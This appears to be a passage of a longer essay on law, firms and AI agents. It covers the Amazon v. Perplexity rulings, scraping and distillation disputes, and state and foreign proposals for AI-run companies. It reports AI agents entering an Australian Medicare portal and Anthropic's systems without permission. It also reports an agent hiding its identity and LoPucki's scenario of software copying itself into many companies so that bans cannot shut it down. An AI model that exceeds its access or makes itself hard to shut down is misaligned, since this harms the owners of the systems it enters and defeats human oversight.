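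Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI shopping bots in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported that Amazon won a temporary order the following March. The trial judge thought that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if it had the customer's. Perplexity appealed, and civil-liberties and technology groups supported it in briefs including the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and the EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

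The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on August 4, 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that much depended on the route the data took. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. On the evidence before the judges, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so they concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon with Perplexity's help. They distinguished an earlier case in which Power Ventures was liable because its own systems had sent messages through Facebook.

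McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the panel as saying that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) contrasts this approach with earlier scraping cases, in which courts asked whether the scraper had authorization. A news report on Stockopedia quotes Judge Eric Tung suggesting a different analogy at the hearing, that the customer might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter.

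The ruling is narrow. Cooley notes that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. The judges said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that they thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice" and that the court rejected Amazon's further challenge on September 10.

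Amazon soon began to rely on contract. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, with a notice saying that unauthorized agents violate the conditions its customers have accepted. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. When it launched Muse, Meta had said the agent could use those details without seeing them.

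In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman says that if every website can exclude people with small print, ordinary browsing becomes legally risky. But website operators need some power to keep out hostile visitors, and Amazon had made its wishes very clear.

Whether Perplexity broke a hacking law doesn't settle how its assistant should behave. A customer can let an AI use her account, but she can't decide for Amazon which software its servers must accept. The most honest course is for the AI to identify itself and, if Amazon refuses it, to tell the customer and let her shop for herself. The drawback is that a dominant store could exclude AI agents to stop its customers from comparing prices. Competition authorities are better placed to deal with that than agents that hide their identity.

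### Copying text and copying models

AI developers also collect large amounts of text to train their models. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, alleging that Anthropic's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped them. Reddit's claims included breach of contract and trespass to chattels. In October Reddit sued Perplexity and several data-collection companies, alleging that they had bypassed Google's access controls to take Reddit posts from its search results. Reddit said it had planted a test post that only Google could reach, and that Perplexity's product reproduced the contents within hours.

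Developers can also copy a model by distillation, which means sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic is itself accused of copying in Reddit's suit.

Distillation resembles the tracked parcels, because the copier buys an ordinary service and studies the result, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. But giving false account details looks like misrepresentation, which the U.S. Code counts as improper, and leading developers' terms commonly forbid using the answers to train competing models.

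Scale may also matter. Compulife ran a website that gave anyone free life-insurance quotes, and a rival's contractor used a bot to collect about 43 million of them. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that this could be improper even though each quote was public, because no person could have gathered so many. It compared the bot to the plane over duPont's plant. In 2024 the same court upheld a finding against the rival.

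That ruling could help an AI developer sue over distillation, but the cases differ. Compulife's secret was the database behind the quotes, and enough quotes could recreate a valuable part of it. A distilled model may imitate Claude's answers without recovering its weights or revealing how Anthropic trained it. If a rival used its real name and accepted no restrictions, the case for calling distillation an intrusion would be weak.

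### When the agent goes in by itself

In 2026 AI agents also entered organizations' systems without permission. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

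In another case, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, deliberately sent agents into Anthropic's business systems. They said the agents got in through third-party software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said it did not expose model weights, source code or conversations. According to eSecurity Planet's October 2026 report on the breach, Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty program, which pays outsiders to report security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

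The outside software in this case is like Northline's dispatch vendor. Both companies treated the entry as an intrusion on Anthropic, although it came through someone else's product. A bug-bounty program also shows that permission can be conditional, since it covers people who test a system within the program's rules but may not cover those who go beyond them.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning leaves a gap for agents that act on their own. If an agent is a tool, the person using it is the one who accesses the computer. But the federal hacking law requires intentional access, and someone who asked an agent to gather public statistics may never have intended it to break into a portal. At the hearing in Amazon's case, one judge asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. Courts might still hold the agent's developer liable for negligence. The gap is a good reason to train agents not to enter systems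 without permission, instead of relying on penalties aimed at people.

### Letting regulators in

Hadfield and Koh argue that the public may need to see further inside firms that build the most advanced AI models. Regulators can usually judge a car or a drug by testing the finished product or using published science. Advanced AI models cost too much for universities and governments to reproduce, and smaller open models don't behave the same way. Evaluating the advanced models therefore requires access to their training data and procedures, which developers keep secret.

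Governments already see some of firms' confidential information. Drug inspectors enter factories, and tax officials can demand financial records. In those cases the government has already decided what it requires of firms, but with AI it would need this information partly to decide whether and how to regulate.

The usual case for secrecy is that firms will invest less in discoveries if rivals can use them for free. Hadfield and Koh accept that ownership supports investment, but point out that economists understand trade secrets less well than patents and copyright. Secrecy about advanced models also has a safety benefit, since a leak could help criminals or hostile governments. Access may also achieve less than regulators hope, because AI firms could manipulate what they share, as banks do with stress tests.

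Regulators can avoid much of this conflict by keeping what they learn confidential. In a 1984 case about pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted to the EPA, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor distinguished public disclosure of trade secrets from their use entirely within the agency. An agency can use a secret without revealing it to competitors, whereas publishing it destroys it. Federal law also forbids officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization, though each additional person who knows a secret could leak it. The argument is therefore much stronger for inspecting advanced developers confidentially than for making them publish their methods.

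An AI that works for one of these developers shouldn't decide on its own to disclose the company's internal records to outsiders. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects individuals who confidentially tell an official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't clearly cover an AI that sends training records to an agency on its own initiative. But if an authorized inspector asks for the records, handing them over is not an intrusion, and the AI shouldn't help the company falsify them.

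### Which account fits

Courts generally let outsiders copy what a firm has released but object when someone bypasses the firm's restrictions on access. The six accounts of the firm differ on whether we should expect courts to draw this distinction.

| A firm is | Is copying from outside allowed? | Is passing a closed gate an intrusion? |
|---|---|---|
| A way to avoid the costs of the market | No clear answer | No clear answer |
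| A web of contracts | Yes, unless the copier agreed not to | Only if it breaks a promise or harms people |
| The assets its owner controls | Yes, because buyers control what they buy | Yes, because the owner decides who uses the asset |
| A legally separate pool of assets | No clear answer | No clear answer, though it shows which company can sue |
| An agent in its own right | Probably, if its decisions are unaffected | Yes, if the intruder interferes with its decisions |
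| An open system with a protected core | Yes, because the firm sent the product out | Yes, because the gate protects the core |

The asset and open-system accounts predict the general pattern best. They differ when someone gets in through a supplier's software, because only the open-system account protects the firm that relies on that software. The reaction to Cathedral's entry fits the open-system account better, though Anthropic presumably owned some of the records the agents reached.

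Neither account explains the Hamidi ruling well. Intel owned the computers and had told Hamidi to stop, and he got around its filter to email the staff, yet the court ruled for him. The contract account explains this better, since under it a stranger's truthful email to an employee is an exchange between two people. It also explains why LinkedIn beat hiQ and why Meta couldn't use its terms to stop Bright Data from scraping while logged out. But it doesn't explain duPont, because the photographers had promised duPont nothing.

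The asset account can explain duPont's claim if the secret itself counts as an asset, but then it needs a separate rule for why duPont could exclude the photographers and not a chemist who worked out the secret from a sample. Under Critch's measure, the difference is whether the information left through duPont's own channels. A simpler test based on physical barriers would not count the aerial photographs as an intrusion, because the plant was open from above.

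None of the six accounts explains why the EPA could take pictures that a competitor could not. The accounts describe the firm, but those cases differ in who wanted the photographs and why. Before flying a drone over Northline's depot, an AI would need to know whether it was working for a rival or a safety inspector, and whether the inspector had the authority to request the flight.

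## Companies with no human members

An AI that works for Northline can ask a manager for permission, but there might be nobody to ask in a company that software runs by itself. The law professor Bayern (2014) argued that American law already allows such a company, and he defended the idea in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). He would use a limited liability company (LLC), an American form whose owners, called members, can arrange almost everything in a private operating agreement.

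### How the founder leaves

Suppose Rosa owns 30 parcel lockers, which she rents to Northline and other carriers. Under Bayern's method she could hand the business to a program in four steps:

1. She forms an LLC with herself as the only member.
2. She has the company adopt an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever the program decides.
3. She transfers the lockers, the computer and any rights in the program to the company.
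4. She withdraws.

The company still owns the lockers and can still make contracts and sue. The program doesn't need to be intelligent. It might only raise the rent when the lockers are full and pay a repairman when a door sticks. It would need some way to get a lawyer, though, because a company that ignores a lawsuit usually loses. Bayern suggests that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer from the start.

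The fourth step is the difficult one because more than twenty states base their LLC laws on a uniform act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern answers that this limit is only a default. It isn't among the rules that the act says an operating agreement can't change, so Rosa's agreement could replace 90 days with 900 years. New York's statute allows 180 days or "such other period" as the agreement provides. But this period gives the last member's representative time to bring in a new member, so a court might doubt that it can last forever.

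Bayern also points out that a dissolved company can still hold property and go to court while it winds up, which can take years. But it should be closing its business during that time, so Rosa's program could hardly keep installing new lockers.

Another version avoids the time limit. Rosa forms two LLCs, A and B, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company now has one member, as the statute requires, but neither has a human member. Traditional corporate law prohibits a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary, but LLC statutes generally have no such rule.

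Bayern also describes a company whose human members can't change anything. Its founder pays 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum each to become members, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. Twenty have promised, for another small payment, always to vote no. Eleven refusals block a change, so the members can't interfere with the program. A law that only required every company to have a human member would therefore achieve very little.

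### Would a court allow it?

The main skeptic is Matthew Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. According to Bayern, Scherer argues that a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC, because New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons". Scherer also thinks courts would find a company with no members absurd, whatever the statute literally allows.

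Bayern replies that New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that several states let people register an LLC before it has any members. To answer the charge of absurdity, he imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbors discover who owns it. If a court dissolved the company, it would be hard to say who should get the house, since the seller has already been paid. It is also unclear what wrong the neighbors could sue over. Lawyers once thought one-person companies were strange too, and Aron Salomon's creditors argued as much in the 1890s.

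This answers the argument from definitions well, but companies that start without members normally wait until they have some before they trade. The house example is also an easy case. The first real case is more likely to be brought by someone the company has injured, and a judge may then have much less patience with a clever operating agreement. No American court appears to have decided the question. One favorable state might be enough, because other states generally leave a company's internal arrangements to the law of the state where it was formed.

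Bayern, Burri and colleagues, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, found less room in Europe for companies with no human members. A German private company can lose its only member, for example if he leaves his shares to the company in his will. Most German scholars think it can then exist only until someone dissolves it, partly because it has nobody to make decisions. Software could make them, but German law requires a company's managing directors to be human.

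Swiss companies also need humans in charge. A Swiss foundation never has members, but it must have human trustees and a purpose that benefits someone. A government authority also supervises it permanently. In Britain a company must have at least one human director, while a limited liability partnership needs only two members, both of which can be companies. Those two companies could agree to let a program run the partnership. If both then withdrew, no rule would end the partnership automatically. But a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar might eventually strike it off because nobody could sign its accounts.

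### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) doubted that an LLC could last without members but accepted that two LLCs could own each other. He thought the result could threaten humanity. To test whether Delaware insists on human directors, he registered a corporation whose charter said that it had no board and that an LLC would manage it. Delaware accepted the charter and later an annual report that named no director. This shows that the registry doesn't check very carefully, but a court might still have rejected the arrangement.

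Bayern had argued that these companies add little danger, since an AI can already do the same things with one willing human partner. LoPucki gave three reasons to disagree. A human partner would balk at some things that software would do. The police can arrest a human. And software can copy itself into new companies within hours, while a human criminal has to recruit people he can trust. Suppose ten jurisdictions are considering a ban on such companies, and each has a 90 percent chance of passing it. A program with a company in only one of them has a 10 percent chance of surviving. If it has a company in all ten, and they decide independently, its chance is

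1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

A company also gives software a respectable identity. A program that extorted bitcoin could keep the money without forming a company, but it would struggle to lease a warehouse or open a bank account. It could invent a human owner, but that would be fraud and someone might discover it, whereas forming an LLC is lawful.

LoPucki's argument about copying is the most convincing of the three. He assumed that software would be ruthless unless someone programmed it otherwise, but he wrote before developers trained language models to refuse many harmful requests. But that training is imperfect, and a malicious founder could choose a model without it. His claim that nobody can deter software may also be too strong. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) points out that an AI agent with goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so a court that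 could take these away might influence it even if it feels no fear.

LoPucki also doubted that governments could find these companies. He cites an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 incorporation firms in 181 countries. Of these firms, 22 percent asked for no identity documents. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most American companies to report who owned or controlled them, but in March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted companies formed in the United States.

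### Members without a company

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group whose rules and funds are run by programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Its members usually hold tokens that let them vote. A DAO often has thousands of members but, unlike Bayern's memberless company, no legal form.

That can be expensive for them. American law generally treats people who carry on a business together for profit as partners, even if they never meant to be, and partners owe the business's debts personally. Reyes and Hurt (2025), in *The Contractarian Joint Venture*, call this "default partnership risk". Three California cases show how it arises:

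- **Ooki DAO.** In 2021 the founders of a crypto-trading service transferred control of it from their LLC to a DAO. The federal derivatives regulator sued the DAO for running an illegal trading business and delivered the court papers through its website's chat box and online forum. The judge accepted this and held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association. Nobody appeared to defend it, and in June 2023 he ordered it to pay $643,542.
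- ***Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*.** A hacker had stolen about $55 million from the same service after tricking one of its developers. Some of the victims sued. In March 2023 a judge ruled that they had plausibly alleged that the DAO was a general partnership and that people who held its voting tokens were partners.
- ***Samuels v. Lido DAO*.** An investor who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO and four investment firms. In November 2024 a judge let the claims proceed against three firms that had allegedly taken part in running Lido, but dismissed the fourth because the investor had not alleged that it did.

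These rulings show a risk of personal liability more than actual liability. The Ooki order was against the DAO itself, and in the other two cases the judges had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true. The cases also leave it unclear whether holding a token is enough to make someone a partner or whether the person must also take part in decisions.

Registering the DAO as a company, known as giving it a legal "wrapper", removes most of this risk. Vermont passed a law in 2018 for LLCs that use blockchain in their governance. Wyoming followed in 2021 with a form of LLC designed for DAOs, and Tennessee, Utah and New Hampshire now have their own versions. Wyoming's original statute required that someone be able to update the programs that ran the organization, and it dissolved a DAO that approved no proposals and took no action for a year. Both rules would hinder a founder who wanted to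 leave software running unattended forever.

LoPucki expected states to compete for company registrations by imposing few restrictions, and the DAO laws partly support his prediction. The sponsor of Tennessee's law wanted the state to become "a beacon for blockchain investment", according to the National Law Review. LexDAO (2022), a guild of "legal engineers", offered Wyoming's legislators amendments to make their law "the preferred option for DAO builders".

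### Bans and experiments

Some states have moved the other way by banning legal personhood for AI systems. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covered animals and natural features. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Tennessee has since become the fourth. By AI Frontiers' count, legislators in twelve states have introduced such bills. Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would also declare that AI systems are not conscious.

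Laws denying personhood to AI have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no legal rights to lose. They mainly prevent judges from recognizing such rights later. AI Frontiers notes that they don't address whether software can run a company, which is already a legal person. Utah and Tennessee deny personhood to AI but let programs carry out much of an organization's governance.

Delaware is considering a type of company made for AI. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC) in which an AI agent would manage daily business. Unlike Bayern's company, an AIC would have one member, who would have to keep it adequately funded. The member would owe the company's debts only if she failed to do that or used the company for fraud or a willful violation of law. Each AIC would keep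 a log of its activities and tell everyone it dealt with that it was part of a test. A committee would decide which companies to admit, officials could suspend them, and the program would end after 30 months. Both writers have a stake in the plan. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the plan's development, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state and would sit on the committee.

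The member could be "a person or an entity", so the final text would need to stop two AICs from owning each other in the way Bayern describes.

Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would protect its owner. The doubt is reasonable because limited liability doesn't cover claims over an owner's own conduct. If Rosa chose an agent she knew was unreliable, an injured customer could argue that the carelessness was hers, not the company's.

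Delaware had not enacted the plan by late November 2026. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, described it as a proposed law on November 19, and Jenkins had said in July that legislators would probably introduce it in 2027. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on October 26 asking for documents about the plan.

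In May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a broader bill, which would create a "non-human corporation" that needs no shareholders. But The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) explains that even the most autonomous version needs a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It also needs a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, and a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply. As of early July, Congress had not decided on the bill.

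### What is left inside

Rosa's old company is clearly a separate pool of assets. Like a charity, it has no owner whose personal creditors could claim the lockers, so in that respect its separation is complete. But it no longer has an owner for limited liability to protect.

If a firm is the assets its owner controls, it matters who can still change the software. The operating agreement gives the software every decision about the lockers. But if Rosa kept the password, she has most of an owner's power without the title. If nobody can change the software, it decides whatever the company's contracts leave open, and no person is the owner under Grossman and Hart's theory.

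The company is a group agent only if its decisions combine several members' views. A program that raises the rent when the lockers are full is at most a very simple agent, and nobody's views go into its decisions. A DAO is much closer to a group agent, since its token holders' majority votes can be inconsistent in the same way as those of Pettit's judges. Bayern notes that the "algorithm" in an operating agreement could also be a procedure that people carry out, so a company with no members could still depend on a crowd's votes.

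An open system might have an unusually clear boundary if software ran it. Unlike the chocolate factory's staff, who go home at night, a program that receives only bookings and payments has few other channels for outside influence. Critch's measure of infiltration could therefore be lower for Rosa's lockers than for almost any firm with employees. However, a computer host that could alter the program would be an obvious way around the gate.

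The contract view holds that only people can be wronged. Suppose a thief empties the locker company's account when the company owes nobody anything and has enough cash elsewhere to keep operating. The theft is still illegal, but it is hard to name a person who has lost anything, unless the agreement directs the profits to someone. The company would be a victim only if the software had interests. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) separates legal status from the capacity to be wronged by treating legal personhood as a way to organize responsibility, whether or not an AI is conscious. Registering the company therefore can't settle whether the software can be wronged.

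Views on the company's constitutional rights differ in a similar way. If a state seized the lockers or banned the company from funding political advertisements, a court could hold that every legal entity has rights. A court that followed the aggregate theory would hold that this company has none, because it has no members. Bayern and colleagues describe a middle course, in which the company could defend its property but not claim a right to influence elections. That seems the most sensible of the three, because carriers who rent the lockers need the company's property to be secure, and the company has no members who would lose a voice if it couldn't campaign.

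### Someone to sue

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a legal form creates "a defined target" for responsibility and damages. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, makes a similar argument for his bill. They are right about software that would otherwise have no traceable owner. If one of Rosa's lockers falls on a courier after she has gone, he can sue the company and a court can seize its property. A program with only a cryptocurrency account would be much harder to pursue.

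Most AI agents, however, already have a person or company behind them. Their victims therefore already have someone to sue, and a new legal form may replace a rich defendant with a poor one. LoPucki expected some founders to give up control of their software for this reason, though they could first program it to send them the profits. WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* reports similar worries about the AIC.

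A lot therefore depends on how much capital the company must hold. Suppose an AIC has capital of $200,000, and its software could adopt a strategy that pays the member an extra $60,000 but has a 10 percent chance of doing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, so the strategy does more harm than good. But the member can lose only the $200,000, so her expected loss is $20,000 and she still gains on average. She would have no financial reason to allow the strategy if the company had to hold more than $600,000. Insurance could also help, if the insurer charged more for risky software.

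Brensing proposes placing each AI-run company under a holding company that people control, and says that a pilot with European companies is in development. Victims could then sue the holding company too, but that helps only as far as it has money and is legally required to pay, and ordinary parent companies usually don't have to pay for harm their subsidiaries cause.

For companies with an identifiable founder or member, the case for a new liability shield looks weak. The case for registration, logs and compulsory funds is much better, and none of these requires protecting the owner. Delaware could test this by admitting some AI-run companies with the shield and some without, then comparing how much harm each group did and how much victims recovered of their losses. Comparing any unpaid claims with the members' other wealth would show how much the shield had cost the victims.

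The test could also show whether penalties influence software. Researchers could raise the fine for a particular breach and see whether the agents committed it less often, including when they had no sign that anyone was checking. The separate question of whether Bayern's original company can exist will probably stay open until a creditor or a state asks a court to dissolve such a company.

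## Legal registers or actual control as the test for an AI's rules

Rosa's locker company would be easy to find in a state register even though no person runs it. Northline's dispatch operation employs plenty of people but has no register entry of its own. Anyone who writes a rule about an organization therefore has to decide which kind of evidence determines its boundary. A formal test uses legal registers and ownership papers, while a functional test uses actual control, access or dependence.

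The choice affects the rules an AI follows as well as the laws that bind its developer. Suppose a developer lets each customer run at most 50 AI agents at a time. If every registered company counts as a customer, Northline can run 1,000 agents by registering enough companies to have 20. If everyone under the same management counts as one customer, Northline gets 50, but somebody has to decide whether its management also runs the franchised depot.

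### A blacklist and its subsidiaries

For years, the US government used a purely formal test in export control. Its Entity List names foreign organizations it considers a security risk, and suppliers need a license to send them certain American technology. The restrictions covered a listed company and its branches in the same country, but not a subsidiary that was a separate legal entity.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), officials warned that listed companies could get around this by registering new ones. The bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, had often had to add such companies to the list by name. Its new "Affiliates Rule" automatically covers any foreign company in which listed companies hold at least 50 percent. The Treasury already used the same threshold for sanctions. Applied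 to some invented companies, it works like this:

| Ownership | Automatically restricted? |
|---|---|
| A listed company owns 50% of company A | Yes |
| Company A owns 50% of company B | Yes, though the listed company's share of B is only a quarter |
| Two unrelated listed companies each own 25% of company C | Yes |
| A listed company owns 49% of company D and chooses its directors | No |

A listed company could therefore free a half-owned subsidiary by selling 1 percent of it to a friendly investor. The bureau tried to limit this by telling exporters to treat a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign that requires more checks. It can also list such a subsidiary by name. A company that the threshold catches unfairly can ask a committee of officials for an exclusion, but the committee must agree unanimously.

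Exporters do much of the work, because they have to find out who owns their customers. They can be liable for a forbidden shipment even if they made an honest mistake, and in some countries reliable ownership records are hard to get.

The rule was in force for only about six weeks, so it is too early to tell whether the threshold works. The bureau suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but the bureau extended it through January 10, 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Until then, a listed company's new subsidiary is generally free of the list's restrictions unless officials add it to the list, but it can't lawfully pass restricted goods to its parent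 without a license.

A company that can't buy advanced chips may still be able to rent time on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to stop firms from avoiding export controls by using data centers in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's name for AI.) According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China or another country on a restricted list.

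This rule applies a functional test to the chips, covering their use as well as their ownership, but a formal test to the customer, based on where its top company has its headquarters. A Chinese firm can't avoid the rule by renting chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, but it might by moving its top company's headquarters there, depending on how officials decide where a headquarters is.

### Splitting a developer in two

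California's law on advanced AI models uses a test of control to decide whose revenue counts toward its size threshold. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations is a frontier developer and must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

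Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, earns $800 million a year. Its owner splits it into Larkfield Models, which trains the models, and Larkfield Services, which advises businesses on using them. Each earns $400 million.

| | Revenue that counts for Larkfield Models | Large developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the split | $800 million | Yes |
| After the split, no affiliates clause | $400 million | No |
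| After the split, with the clause and one owner | $800 million | Yes |
| After the split, with the clause and unrelated owners | $400 million | No |

These figures assume that each company has had a full year of revenue since the split. Without the affiliates clause, the owner could escape sooner by moving the training to a company registered this January, which had no revenue last year. He could also have Services sell the models to customers and pay Models a price low enough to keep Models' revenue under $500 million.

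If the owner sold Services to strangers, Models really would be a smaller business, but its models would be as dangerous as before. The legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they accepted that these companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

The Act's definitions don't specify what counts as control, which determines whether two companies are affiliates. If Larkfield's owner sold 60 percent of Services but kept a contract that let him direct its business, a court would have to decide whether he still controlled it. The definitions also don't specify whether sales between affiliates count toward revenue. If customers pay Services $300 million and Services pays Models $250 million, the two companies' revenues add up to $550 million, though the group took in only $300 million from outside.

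The Act counts affiliates' revenue but apparently not their computing power. Suppose Models trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and another Larkfield company continues the training with 6 × 10²⁵ more. The finished model is over the threshold, but whether someone is a frontier developer depends on how much computing "the person has used", and neither company used enough alone. A court might still attribute the first company's computing to the second, because the Act counts the original training run toward the model's total.

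New York's RAISE Act leaves less room for that argument. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same threshold and the same definition of an affiliate, but it defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". A large developer must also disclose its main owners, and file again whenever ownership of the model changes. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, about 0.1 percent of Larkfield's revenue, so splitting the company to avoid these duties might cost more than it saved. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

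California will review its definitions every year, starting with recommendations due by January 1, 2027. The state's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the reviewers must consider, including how simple a definition is, whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These three criteria all favor formal tests. Outsiders, for instance, can often look up a company's parent but can rarely find out who controls its decisions in practice.

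### Hiring the team and leaving the company

A firm can absorb much of another without owning any of it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer, including two of its three founders, and paid for a license to its models. In July 2025 Google made a deal worth about $2.4 billion with Windsurf, which made AI software for programmers, to get a nonexclusive license and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Inflection did not become a subsidiary of Microsoft, nor Windsurf of Google, so a clause that defines affiliates by ownership would not cover either pair.

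American merger-notification rules cover purchases of shares and assets, but they don't cover hiring and usually don't cover nonexclusive licenses. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reports that the chipmaker Nvidia licensed technology from Groq and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia chose that structure to avoid an antitrust review.

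British regulators use a more functional test. In September 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, because a team and its know-how can amount to part of a business. It then cleared the deal because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition.

An AI that followed people in the same way could make a bad mistake. Suppose a rival hires Northline's chief dispatcher and her whole team. Northline's scheduling AI has taken orders from them for years, and it might conclude that the real Northline had moved with them. The AI should stop obeying them on the day they leave, because their authority came from their jobs and not from their skills. A competition authority could still reasonably treat the same hiring as a takeover, since it needs to know whether the market has lost a competitor, while the AI needs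 to know who may give it orders.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should act on, namely Anthropic itself, operators (who build products with Claude) and users. A large company and a lone programmer can both be operators, because the label depends on someone's role in the conversation. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its versions from late 2025, ranks OpenAI's instructions above developers' and developers' above users'. Under both documents, an instruction the model finds in a web page or an email has no authority by default.

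Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules also give outsiders some protection. Anthropic wants Claude to stay within what its principals have authorized, and not to harm or deceive third parties on their behalf. It lists privacy, intellectual property and the rule of law among the things Claude should weigh, and it forbids Claude outright from helping with seriously damaging cyberattacks. OpenAI tells its models to keep to an agreed scope when they act on their own, to limit side effects, and to respect people's privacy and creators' rights.

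Neither document has a test for where a company ends. If the operator, Northline Inc., asks for the payroll files of its subsidiary, Northline Vans Ltd, neither document has a rule for deciding whether the subsidiary is a third party or whether its parent can consent for it.

Anthropic comes closest to such a test when it describes itself. If Claude's principals disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. If someone steals the model or an employee tries to train it without authorization, Claude should withdraw its help. Possessing the model or working at Anthropic is therefore not enough to speak for the company. This resembles Pettit's account, in which an organization's views are those its own procedures produce.

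### Northline under six accounts

The six accounts of the firm would give an AI more specific guidance about Northline:

| A firm is | Where the line falls at Northline | What an AI following it would protect |
|---|---|---|
| A way to avoid the costs of the market | Around the work that its managers direct, such as the mechanics' | Honest prices and quotes, but not the line itself |
| A web of contracts | Nowhere | Every person affected, including drivers, customers and strangers |
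| The assets its owner controls | Around both companies, their vans and the drivers who use them | The owner's right to decide how to use the vans and the data |
| A legally separate pool of assets | Around each registered company | Each company's money, for that company's own creditors |
| An agent in its own right | Around the managers and software that form its decisions | Those decisions, against tampering |
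| An open system with a protected core | Around the dispatch office and its channels, including the vendor's servers | The gates, whoever owns them |

An AI could apply the pool-of-assets account using only the company register and ownership papers. It is also the only account under which the firm's boundary would move if Northline transferred its vans to a new subsidiary. None of the six accounts puts the franchised depot clearly inside the firm.

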